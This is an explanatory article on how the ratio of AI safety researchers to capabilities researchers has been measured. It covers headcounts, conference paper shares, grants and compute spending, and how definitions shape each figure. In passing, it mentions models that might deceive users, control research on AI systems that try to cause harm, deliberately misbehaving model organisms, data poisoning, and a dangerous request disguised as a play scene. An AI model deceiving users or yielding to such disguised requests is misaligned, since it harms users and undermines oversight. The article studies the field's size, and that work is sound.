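# The ratio of AI safety researchers to capabilities researchers, as a measure and as a target

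## What the ratio compares and where the quoted figures come from

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of AI research, and people who want it to grow often express this as a ratio of researchers. They say that a few hundred people work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, while tens of thousands work on making the systems more powerful. Newcomers usually meet the ratio as a single sentence in a talk, an essay or a careers guide. People use it mainly to argue that society neglects the problem, so one more researcher would make a large difference. Some also find it encouraging, because if hardly anyone has tried to make advanced AI safe, the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that none exists.

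AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. By itself, the term means technical research, such as experiments on how a model behaves. It covers governance work, which deals with laws, standards and company policy, only where a count expressly includes it. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Careful counts use full-time equivalents (FTE), so two researchers who each spend half their working week on safety count as one. When the comparison is between machines rather than people, the unit is compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems.

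People often confuse a ratio with a share. If there is 1 safety researcher for every 99 capabilities researchers, the headcount ratio is 1:99 and safety's share of the total is 1 percent. In general, a ratio of 1:N is a share of 1/(N+1). The difference hardly matters when N is in the hundreds, but it matters a good deal near the levels that campaigners have asked for, because a share of one third is a ratio of 1:2, while a ratio of 1:3 is a share of one quarter.

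People also use such numbers either to measure how effort currently divides between safety and capabilities or to set a target for how it should divide. The headcounts from 2022 and 2023 are measures. The 2023 call for one third of AI research budgets to go to safety and OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute are targets, though for money and compute rather than numbers of researchers.

It is easy to slide from using a figure as a measure to using it as a target. In *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*, Woods and Ace (2022) estimated that about 150 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier, and added, "We probably need more like tens of thousands." (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) The larger figure is based on a separate claim about the history of science rather than on the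 estimate of 150. The claim is that a significant breakthrough usually takes thousands or tens of thousands of scientists, most of whom fail.

A commenter under the post disputed that claim. The commenter wrote that companies with a hard technical problem assign their best people to it, not ten thousand people, that groups of 20 often outdo efforts of thousands, and that nobody knew how to give 10,000 people useful work on alignment. The reply was that the 10,000 could spread over hundreds of organisations, and that it would be surprising if 150 happened to be the best size. The two sides disagreed about how research output grows with the number of researchers, not about the headcount, so a better headcount would not have resolved the disagreement.

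### The estimate of 300

Much of the popular comparison goes back to an estimate in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile of AI risk that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in August 2022 for people deciding what to work on. It estimated that only around 300 people were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power. About two thirds of them did technical safety research, and the rest did strategy and policy research or advocacy. 80,000 Hours used the number as evidence of the problem's neglectedness, meaning how little effort it receives relative to its importance.

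Benjamin Hilton, who made the estimate for 80,000 Hours, explained his method in a footnote to *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. He started from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and estimated what proportion of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risk. He warned that this involved "a lot of subjective judgement", for example about whether a research agenda was about safety. The total would be too low if the database was missing people, and too high if it listed some people twice or still included some who had left. He was 90 percent confident that the true number was between around 100 and around 1,500 people.

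80,000 Hours left the interval out of its own podcast description, which gives the figure as "around 300 people worldwide". In October 2022 the number reached a much wider audience through State of AI (2022), an annual slide report by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth. Their slide on safety credits 80,000 Hours and gives an estimated 300 researchers working full-time on AI safety. It omits the interval and counts people who did advocacy as researchers. The essay that announced the slides, State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022), gives the estimate as 300 safety researchers "now working at large AI labs", although Hilton's 300 covered the whole world, including charities and universities.

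The launch essay also set the 300 beside the "under 100" of the previous year's edition. The number of safety staff at the big companies probably grew somewhat over that year, but these figures can't show that it tripled, because they came from different counts and the 300 was an estimate whose maker allowed for anything from 100 to 1,500.

In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the figure from 300 FTE to 400. The LessWrong version of the update, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, gives a narrower interval, 200 to 1,000, and puts about three quarters of the 400 in technical research. It also estimates that about 800 more people work in complementary roles, a number it calls highly uncertain.

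The old estimate put the whole field at 300 people and implied only about 200 technical researchers. The new estimate put the field at 400, three quarters of whom, or 300, were technical researchers. From January 2023, a writer who quoted "300 safety researchers" without a date could therefore mean either the whole field or the technical researchers alone.

### Thirty to one

On 9 March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit known for criticizing social media, gave a talk about the race to release AI products. The center says the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, has since had 3.6 million views. According to the transcript, Harris imagined a listener assuming that there must at least be many safety researchers. Without naming a source, he answered that there is "a 30 to one gap" between the people "building and doing gain of function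 research on AIs" and those who work on safety. Gain of function is a term from virology for experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or more dangerous.

A plausible source for Harris's figure is the State of AI slide with the 300 researchers, which had been public for five months when Harris spoke. The slide also has a chart, "Researchers by venue/field", with "30x" written on it. The slide's notes contain the code behind the chart, which collects the names from a conference's online list of posters and removes duplicates. For NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, it found 7,497 names in 2021 and 8,872 in 2022. Dividing 8,872 by 300 gives 29.6. The matching numbers don't prove that Harris used the slide, since the figure may have come from somebody else or from an unpublished count.

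If the figure came from the slide, the talk changed its meaning. The 8,872 are people named on posters at one conference in one year. Some of them study mathematical theory, some apply machine learning to medicine, and some work on safety and so belong on the other side of the ratio. The count leaves out engineers who build large models at companies but publish nothing. "People building and doing gain of function research" is a poor description of this group. The 300 is also uncertain. With Hilton's interval in place of his central figure, the ratio could be anything from about 6:1 to about 89:1. By March 2023 Hilton had already raised his estimate to 400, which would have made the ratio 22:1.

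Harris has since switched to a ratio that compares money. In April 2026, according to Shortform's podcast summary *AI Expert Warns*, he cited a gap of 2,000 to 1 and credited it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Because this figure and the one from the 2023 talk measure different things, the nearly seventyfold difference between them doesn't show that the imbalance grew over those three years.

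### Three hundred to one

Twenty days after the talk, in the 29 March essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) compared 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio ten times as steep as the talk's. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Readers have remembered both numbers correctly but tend to leave out the word "plausibly", which he put before the 100,000.

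Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay on the site For Our Posterity, took the figure of 300 full-time technical safety researchers from "a recent post", which he did not name in the text. He called the figure plausible "if we're counting generously". The most likely candidate for the post is Stephen McAleese's 2022 count, which also found 300 technical researchers, according to his *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025).

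There is much less evidence for the 100,000 figure. Aschenbrenner started from the 30,000 people who attended the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and judged that at least 100,000 researchers might be working on machine learning and AI "in total". He didn't show how he got from 30,000 to 100,000. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had used "100,000+" for capabilities researchers in a Twitter thread the year before. The body of Aschenbrenner's essay uses the 100,000 figure for everyone who works on AI, but the opening summary calls them "ML capabilities researchers". The difference is large, because a good part of machine learning research has little to do with advancing the most capable systems. Dividing 100,000 by 300 gives 333, which Aschenbrenner rounded to about 300:1.

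Both popular ratios may use 300 for the safety side (the 30:1 ratio does only if Harris took it from the slide), but the two figures count different people. The slide's 300 traces back to Hilton's estimate of everyone in the field, including policy researchers and advocates, while Aschenbrenner's 300 counts only technical researchers. If both ratios use 300, the tenfold gap between them comes from who is counted on the other side. The table keeps the safety side at 300 and varies the other side, using only numbers from the slide's notes and the essay. The ratios and shares are calculated from those numbers.

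| People set against 300 safety researchers | Number | Ratio | Safety share | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names on ICML posters, 2021 | 3,864 | 1:13 | 7.2% | State of AI |
| Names on NeurIPS posters, 2022 | 8,872 | 1:30 | 3.3% | State of AI |
| Names on posters at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR (a third large conference), 2022, added together | 17,319 | 1:58 | 1.7% | State of AI |
| People attending ICML, 2021 | 30,000 | 1:100 | 1.0% | For Our Posterity |
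| Researchers in machine learning and AI worldwide, a guess | 100,000 | 1:333 | 0.3% | For Our Posterity |

The third row counts people twice if they published at two of the conferences, so it is somewhat too high. Comparing the first and fourth rows is more informative. Both cover the same conference in the same year, and nearly eight times as many people attended as had their names on a poster.

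Aschenbrenner also gave figures for single companies. OpenAI had about 7 researchers on its scalable alignment team, which studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, out of about 400 staff. In a note, he offered guesses for the others, saying he did not have great numbers: 10 to 20 people at DeepMind out of more than 1,000, close to nobody at Google Brain, and 20 to 30 at Anthropic out of somewhat over 100. These researchers made up a bit under 2 percent of staff at OpenAI and roughly a fifth to a quarter at Anthropic. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic figure includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, while the OpenAI and DeepMind figures do not, and because the staff totals include people who do no research. Even so, the ratios at the companies that built the most advanced systems of the day differed considerably from his worldwide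 figure of 300:1.

The essay also relied on the ratio less than later quotation suggests. Aschenbrenner wrote that his alarm came mainly from reading the research, very little of which seemed to him to address the core of the problem. He saw the large number of capabilities researchers as a reason for optimism, because talented people could move to safety work once the field took the danger seriously. He called for billion-dollar efforts and for the best machine learning researchers to join them, but did not say what the ratio should be.

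All these figures are now out of date. The more recent *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, 1,100 in total.

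## Who is counted on each side

Stephen McAleese counted about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025 by adding up estimates for individual organisations. For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, he searched for groups that work on technical AI safety and listed each one in a spreadsheet with its founding year, a category such as interpretability, and an estimate of its full-time equivalents. He based each estimate on the group's team page, LinkedIn, its publications and the people associated with it. He told a reader who asked that the number was "an intuitive guess based on this information".

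The rows add up to 629 FTE. McAleese marks three groups, with 25 FTE in total, as closed in 2024. Removing them leaves 604, which he rounds to 600. More than half of the remaining groups have five people or fewer. The six largest entries make up about a third of the total, so errors in them could affect it most: the British government's AI Security Institute (50); Anthropic (40); METR (31), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; Google DeepMind (30); Apart Research (30); and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). OpenAI has 15.

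McAleese counted non-technical work in the same way and reached about 500 FTE, up from about 100 in 2022. Many of these people are not researchers. The biggest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50. Groups that he classes as advocacy have 79, including 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. His combined total of 1,100 is therefore not a count of "safety researchers".

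Looser counting also explains part of the fivefold rise in non-technical work. In 2022, McAleese settled on 4 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, after a reader challenged his first figure. His 2025 table lists 25. A researcher at the centre commented that its work ranges widely over ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerns the governance of very advanced AI. A quarter of the 25 would be about 6 people. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated in some cases.

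### How fast the field has grown

McAleese also estimated the field's growth, but his spreadsheet gives each group's size only for 2025. He assumed that every group had been that size since it started, added up the groups that existed in each year from 2010, and fitted an exponential curve to the totals, which rises by 21 percent a year. The assumption puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. One reader who had been around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide did such research that year, compared with about 50 in McAleese's model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

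The technical field probably grew by between 16 and 26 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The higher rate comes from the published totals, which doubled from 300 to 600. It probably exaggerates the growth, because the 2025 list includes groups that McAleese had missed in 2022. The lower rate comes from taking the groups in the 2025 spreadsheet that existed in 2022 and counting them at their present size, which gives totals of 386 for 2022 and 604 for 2025. It understates the growth, because some of those groups were smaller in 2022.

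Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years always went up. His estimate for 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2022 to more than 100 in 2025. The reader suggested that each time McAleese updates the list, he discovers groups that had already been at work for years. If so, the current list is missing such groups too, and the reader roughly calculated that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations but gave a second cause. In his 2022 model, each group grew linearly from one person, while in the 2025 model each group starts at full size, which by itself raises the estimates for early years. The reader's correction is therefore probably too large, though the true number could plausibly be higher than McAleese's estimate.

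Most of the corrections to single entries would raise the count of safety researchers. A reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table listed 30. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, while the table listed 10. The same person said that the list lacked several Chinese groups, some of which describe themselves as AI safety groups. One correction lowered the count. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 people, and McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30.

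The commenter from Berkeley also made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, when plenty of people work on safety elsewhere. A professor who works full-time on making models resist attack, but whose department isn't labelled "AI safety", doesn't appear in the spreadsheet. The count also includes some staff of safety organisations who do other work, but the commenter expected the missing people to outnumber them. McAleese agreed that his figure was a proxy for the size of the field.

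### Inside the large companies

The method is least reliable for large companies, where a safety team works among thousands of other employees. A reader surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked how McAleese had reached them. He answered that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He added that he might have underestimated, because both companies were growing quickly and many of their staff might work on safety some of the time.

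Six months later, a different method produced much higher figures. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Olson (2026) asked the leading AI companies how many people they employed on safety. When they declined to say, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Its software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff who do safety-related work. It found 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

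McAleese's table lists 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has no row for xAI. Hiring between September 2025 and March 2026 explains part of the gap between 85 and Glass.ai's 373, but the definitions probably explain more. McAleese looked for research teams, while Glass.ai looked for anyone whose job is to make AI safe for human use. In Olson's description, that covers alignment, keeping systems secure and keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's figure would raise his total for the technical field from 604 to about 890 people, but the new total would mix two definitions.

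Glass.ai's figure could be too high or too low. Staff at AI companies often have the job title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what they work on, and some people say little about their work online, so a crawler will miss some who work on safety. Glass.ai deliberately included people with such titles if they might work on safety, so it may also have counted some who don't. Olson called the result a rough approximation that probably misses relevant staff.

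OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job.

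Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and McAleese had admitted the same weakness in his own method, but outsiders can't check it. Olson took the companies' silence as a sign that safety might not be the priority they claim, but a company might also stay silent to hide its staffing from competitors or to avoid a dispute over whom it had labelled as safety staff. Still, only the companies know what their employees work on, and until they publish that information, 373 remains a better guide than a general assurance that the number is higher.

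### Work on the boundary

Work counts as safety research because of its purpose, and a lot of work has two purposes. People in the field call research dual-use when it advances both safety and capabilities, and anyone calculating the ratio has to decide how to count the people who do it.

Training on human feedback is probably the hardest case to classify. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that score well. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to teach systems goals that nobody can write down exactly, but it also made chatbots helpful enough to sell. One engineer might collect ratings of how well a model refuses to help a poisoner, while another collects ratings of how well its code runs. If work is classified by purpose, the first engineer does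 safety work and the second does capabilities work, although they use the same method on the same model. A third engineer, who maintains the training software they both use, fits neither side.

The case for counting interpretability as safety research is stronger, because a developer who can see what happens inside a model has some chance of noticing that it is deceiving its users. The same knowledge can also help make a model faster or better at its tasks. McAleese counts all interpretability work as safety. The groups he classes under interpretability have 122 FTE, a fifth of his technical total of 604. He gives each organisation a single category, so the 122 includes all 40 people at Anthropic. A critic who thought interpretability mainly helped capabilities would cut the total to 482.

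The groups McAleese classes under evaluations, including METR, have another 100 people. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. If a test shows that a model is poor at hacking, its developer can use the result to decide what to restrict, but also what to improve. There is still a good case for counting these people as safety researchers, since most work outside the companies that build the models and have no product to improve.

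Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when its input is unusual or hostile. A driver-assistance system should recognise a stop sign covered in stickers, and a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request even when the user disguises it as a scene from a play. McAleese's broadest category includes robustness work. But customers also want systems that don't fail on odd input, so a company would pay for much of this work even if it cared nothing about catastrophe. Someone measuring how much effort goes into preventing harm should include it, but might leave it out when measuring how much effort depends on people caring about safety.

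Filters against misuse have a clearer safety purpose, but not everyone who works on them does research. A company might train a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, to recognise requests for help with biological weapons so that it can block the answers. The people who design and test the classifier do safety research, while those who review flagged accounts every day also prevent serious harm but don't do research. Glass.ai, which looked for safety-related jobs of every kind, would count both groups if it found them. McAleese would count at most the designers.

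Security staff are similarly hard to classify. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, protects the company's property and also keeps the model away from people who would remove its safeguards. An engineer in the same department who protects the payroll system does ordinary corporate security work. A count based on crawled job titles can hardly separate the two. McAleese's technical table lists only 21 FTE under AI security, all at small specialist organisations, so it leaves out nearly everyone who guards the large companies' models.

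Fairness research studies whether an AI system treats groups of people differently without good reason. Whether it counts as safety research depends on what counts as serious harm. A system that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits does serious harm but doesn't threaten human extinction. McAleese's 2022 count covered only work on existential risk and expressly left out bias. His 2025 list of non-technical groups nonetheless includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both of which mainly study how AI affects people and society now. Including all fairness research would add far more than 30 people, since the field has its own conferences.

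Counting in full-time equivalents (FTE) should in theory account for an engineer who does both kinds of work. But nobody outside the company knows how much of her week goes to safety, so a count by team leaves out her safety work. If the roughly 10,600 people whom Glass.ai didn't identify as safety staff spent 5 percent of their time on safety, they would add about 530 FTE to the 373, and the ratio at the four companies would go from about 1:28 to about 1:11. No published evidence supports 5 percent over 1 percent or 10 percent. The calculation shows only that Anthropic's objection could be important if time records supported it.

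### Who belongs on the other side

People have estimated the number of capabilities researchers less carefully than the number of safety researchers. McAleese went through 70 technical organisations one by one to count safety researchers, and people then divide Aschenbrenner's guess of 100,000 capabilities researchers by McAleese's total. A fair comparison would apply the same test to both groups, so if the safety count includes only people whose main purpose is safety, the capabilities count should include only people whose main purpose is capabilities.

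Conference attendance fails that test badly, because the 30,000 people who attended ICML in 2021 included students, recruiters and people who had come to learn. The conference was also online that year, which made it easy to attend. Lists of published authors, such as the 8,872 names from NeurIPS, include only people who did some research, but they omit company staff who publish nothing. Both figures are several years old, and the field has changed a great deal since.

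Figures for total staff at the leading companies are more recent, and more relevant because those companies build the most capable systems, but they include everyone on the payroll. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees fell from 61 to 56 percent of Anthropic's workforce over a year, while sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found the same trend in job advertisements. Sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's in a year, and the increase was strongest in technical jobs that help customers use AI. So even "technical staff" includes a growing number of people who don't do research.

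Counting non-technical staff can distort the ratio, as Anthropic's figures show. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes a registration statement that puts the company's workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff dates from mid-March 2026. If the workforce grew steadily, Anthropic had roughly 3,100 employees by then if it grew by a constant percentage, or 3,950 if it grew by a constant number of people. The 119 would then be 3 to 4 percent of all staff, a ratio to other staff of between 1:25 and 1:32. If only technical staff, 56 percent of the total, were counted, the ratio would be between 1:14 and 1:18.

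Aschenbrenner guessed that Anthropic had 20 to 30 safety staff in early 2023, roughly a fifth to a quarter of its employees. Taken at face value, his estimate and Glass.ai's imply that the number of safety staff grew four- to sixfold in three years while their share of the company fell steeply. Glass.ai used a wider definition of safety, which would raise the share, so the change in definition can't explain the fall. Much of the fall probably came from Anthropic growing faster outside its safety teams, in sales as well as in research.

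A narrow count of capabilities researchers would include only the people who make the most advanced systems possible. Mediafax's *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe*, a Romanian news report relaying a Euronews analysis, cites unnamed experts who believe that probably only a few hundred researchers and technical leaders worldwide can build such systems. This is weak evidence for any particular number. Comparing all 373 safety staff with those few hundred people would make the two sides look about equal, but only because the builders were selected for exceptional ability and the safety staff were not. A fair comparison would count only the few safety researchers whom experts consider equally hard to replace.

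The table shows how much the ratio changes depending on who is counted. The ratios and shares are calculated from the figures above. The estimate for technical staff assumes that all four companies have the same proportion of technical employees as Anthropic, and that all 373 safety staff are technical.

| Safety side | Other side | Ratio | Safety share | Where the two sides differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
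| 300 technical FTE, 2022 | 100,000 researchers in machine learning and AI, a guess | 1:333 | 0.3% | One side is a list of specialists, the other an entire field |
| 600 technical FTE, 2025 | The same 100,000 | 1:167 | 0.6% | As above, and the guess is about three years older than the count |
| 482 technical FTE, 2025, without interpretability groups | The same 100,000 | 1:207 | 0.5% | As above |
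| 1,100 technical and non-technical FTE, 2025 | The same 100,000 | 1:91 | 1.1% | Regulators and campaigners count on the safety side only |
| 85 FTE at three companies, 2025 | About 10,900 other staff of four companies, 2026 | 1:128 | 0.8% | Research teams against all kinds of staff, and xAI is on one side only |
| 373 safety staff of four companies, 2026 | About 10,600 other staff of the same companies | 1:28 | 3.4% | Same companies and date, but the other side includes sales and administration |
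| 373 safety staff of four companies, 2026 | About 5,800 other technical staff, if Anthropic is typical | 1:16 | 6.1% | Closest match, but it rests on an assumption about three companies |

None of the rows compares safety researchers with capabilities researchers in the strict sense. The four rows with 100,000 are the worst matches, because most of the people on the other side have little to do with the systems that worry safety researchers. The rows with Glass.ai's 373 are better, since both sides come from the same companies at the same time, but they show only how the leading companies divide their own staff. They leave out the AI Security Institute, METR, the universities and every other safety group outside the four companies, as well as capabilities researchers at Meta and in China.

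The change from 1:333 to 1:167 over three years doesn't show that the imbalance halved, because only the safety side was counted again. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. At that rate, if there were 100,000 capabilities researchers in 2022, there were about 220,000 to 275,000 by 2025, and the ratio had widened to between 1:366 and 1:457. These figures are as uncertain as the guesses behind them, but they show that the number of safety researchers can grow without their share growing.

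### Work that people no longer do

These ratios all assume that people do the research, which was a safe assumption in 2022 but has become less safe since. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August 2026 AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organisations, the figure was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express. Some of the agents' work is safety work. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from the company's stock market filing that Anthropic increasingly uses its model Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, as well as to run experiments and write code.

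A headcount still gives the right ratio if safety researchers and capabilities researchers use agents equally, but it can be far off if they don't. Suppose a company has one safety researcher for every 28 other researchers, and safety researchers direct 6 hours of agent work for each hour of their own while the others direct 19. The ratio of total hours, human and agent, is then 1:80. An hour of an agent's work isn't worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, so the example shows only the direction of the error.

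Human attention still limits how much the agents can usefully do. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A count of people therefore still measures a scarce resource, the people available to choose the questions and check the answers. But it no longer measures how much research gets done, and a company could multiply its capabilities research by giving the same researchers more computing power.

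## Shares of papers, money and compute

Paper counts come closer than headcounts to measuring what researchers produce, while counts of money or compute measure what they use. These units also make it easier to compare safety and capabilities work using the same source, because a conference programme lists papers of every kind and a company's records cover all its chips. But each count leaves out a different part of safety work, so the shares differ from one another and from those based on headcounts.

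### Papers

In 2026 a small team collected all 55,794 papers that three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The team used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class.

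| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

NeurIPS takes place late in the year, so the last row covers only ICLR and ICML. That probably doesn't distort the share much, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

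The team describes the rise from 0.3 to 8.3 percent as roughly 25-fold, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. If the model missed another nine, perhaps because researchers then described the same ideas in different words, the true 2019 share was twice as high and the growth half as large. The more recent rise is much more certain, because safety papers went from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and a few dozen errors in either year would still leave a large increase.

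When a model reads only titles and abstracts, its classifications depend on how authors describe their work. Some authors probably started mentioning safety in their abstracts as the subject became more popular, without changing what they studied. The team concedes that the boundary between safety and neighbouring classes is unclear. It published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can at least check individual decisions.

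Paper counts, like headcounts, depend on how disputed topics are classified. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, with 457. If both were excluded because they were thought to mainly help capabilities, nearly half of the safety papers would be removed, leaving 2.2 percent of the total. Some topics that people in the field consider central hardly appear. The team found nine papers on control, which is about limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. It found five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

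The conference count excludes preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so those low numbers don't mean that hardly anyone works on control. The 8.3 percent is a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research exists.

An older and much broader estimate is from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research through a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put safety at 2 percent of all AI research, with about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. That is nearly three times the share in the conference count for roughly the same period, in which 114 of the 16,042 papers from 2019 to 2022, or 0.7 percent, were about safety.

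Different definitions probably explain most of that gap. ETO's safety articles include work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, all of which the conference team placed in other classes. ETO also includes work on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. ETO says it had to develop its own definition because there are "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out". The totals differ too, since ETO covers all kinds of AI articles with an English title or abstract, while the three conferences accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions.

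ETO's 2 percent uses a wider definition than the 8.3 percent for 2026, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth, which was probably steeper on a consistent definition. In ETO's own series, the number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found an especially large jump in 2023, though its title indicates that ETO still considered the amount of safety research very small.

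Paper counts work less well for single companies. A company has commercial reasons to keep its best capabilities results secret and fewer reasons to hide its safety work, so safety probably makes up a larger share of its published research than of all its research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of research that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had put online and used a language model to estimate how likely each was to be about safety. It says readers should discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because adding a paper to an index differs from posting on the front page of a company's website. According to the same source, DeepMind's share better reflects how researchers spend their time.

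### Money

Grants are the most visible part of safety spending to outsiders. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in 2026 that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. It expected the total to rise well above $1 billion within a year, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their owners have more money to donate. If so, the growth of safety grants will depend partly on the success of the companies that build the most capable systems.

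The estimate also depends heavily on a few large donors. The conference team searched its safety papers for acknowledgements and found the foundation Open Philanthropy in 120 of them. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appeared in 10.

These grants are tiny beside what the industry spends on chips and data centres, so comparing the two gives ratios far more extreme than any headcount. Harris's figure of 2,000 to 1 is similarly extreme. If safety spending is $250 million to $600 million, the range ChinaTalk gives, that ratio would require $500 billion to $1.2 trillion on the other side, far more than any plausible estimate of research spending alone.

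The ratio of safety grants to AI company spending depends heavily on which spending is counted, as Anthropic's finances show. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated from the company's stock market filing that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. It also calculated that Anthropic had signed up for roughly $800 billion of further chip capacity, and that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average. The table compares one year of Western safety grants with each of these sums, using ratios calculated from the figures above.

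| Spending on the other side | Amount | Ratio of grants to spending | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 1:7 to 1:16 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use, first half of 2026, doubled to give a year | $11.9 billion | 1:20 to 1:47 | Tom's Hardware |
| Average yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest compute deals | $103 billion | 1:172 to 1:412 | Tom's Hardware |
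| All the further chip capacity Anthropic has signed up for | $800 billion | 1:1,333 to 1:3,200 | Tom's Hardware |

The ratio of one company's contracts alone to the grants is thus about 2,000 to 1, but the comparison is poor. The grants cover one year, while the contracts run for several. The company will use some of the capacity to answer paying customers' questions, which is neither safety research nor capabilities research. The grants also pay mostly for people, while the contracts pay for hardware and so leave out the salaries of the company's own researchers.

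Even the first row has a serious flaw, because it compares philanthropic funding for safety with companies' own spending on capabilities. It leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety research, such as the budget of the British government's AI Security Institute.

A better comparison would be between one company's spending on safety research and the rest of its research budget. Outsiders can't make this comparison for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which cites Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, about 80 of the 261 pages of main text deal with risk factors, but the company doesn't disclose how much it has spent on safety research. Anthropic does tell investors in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety spending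 are unclear.

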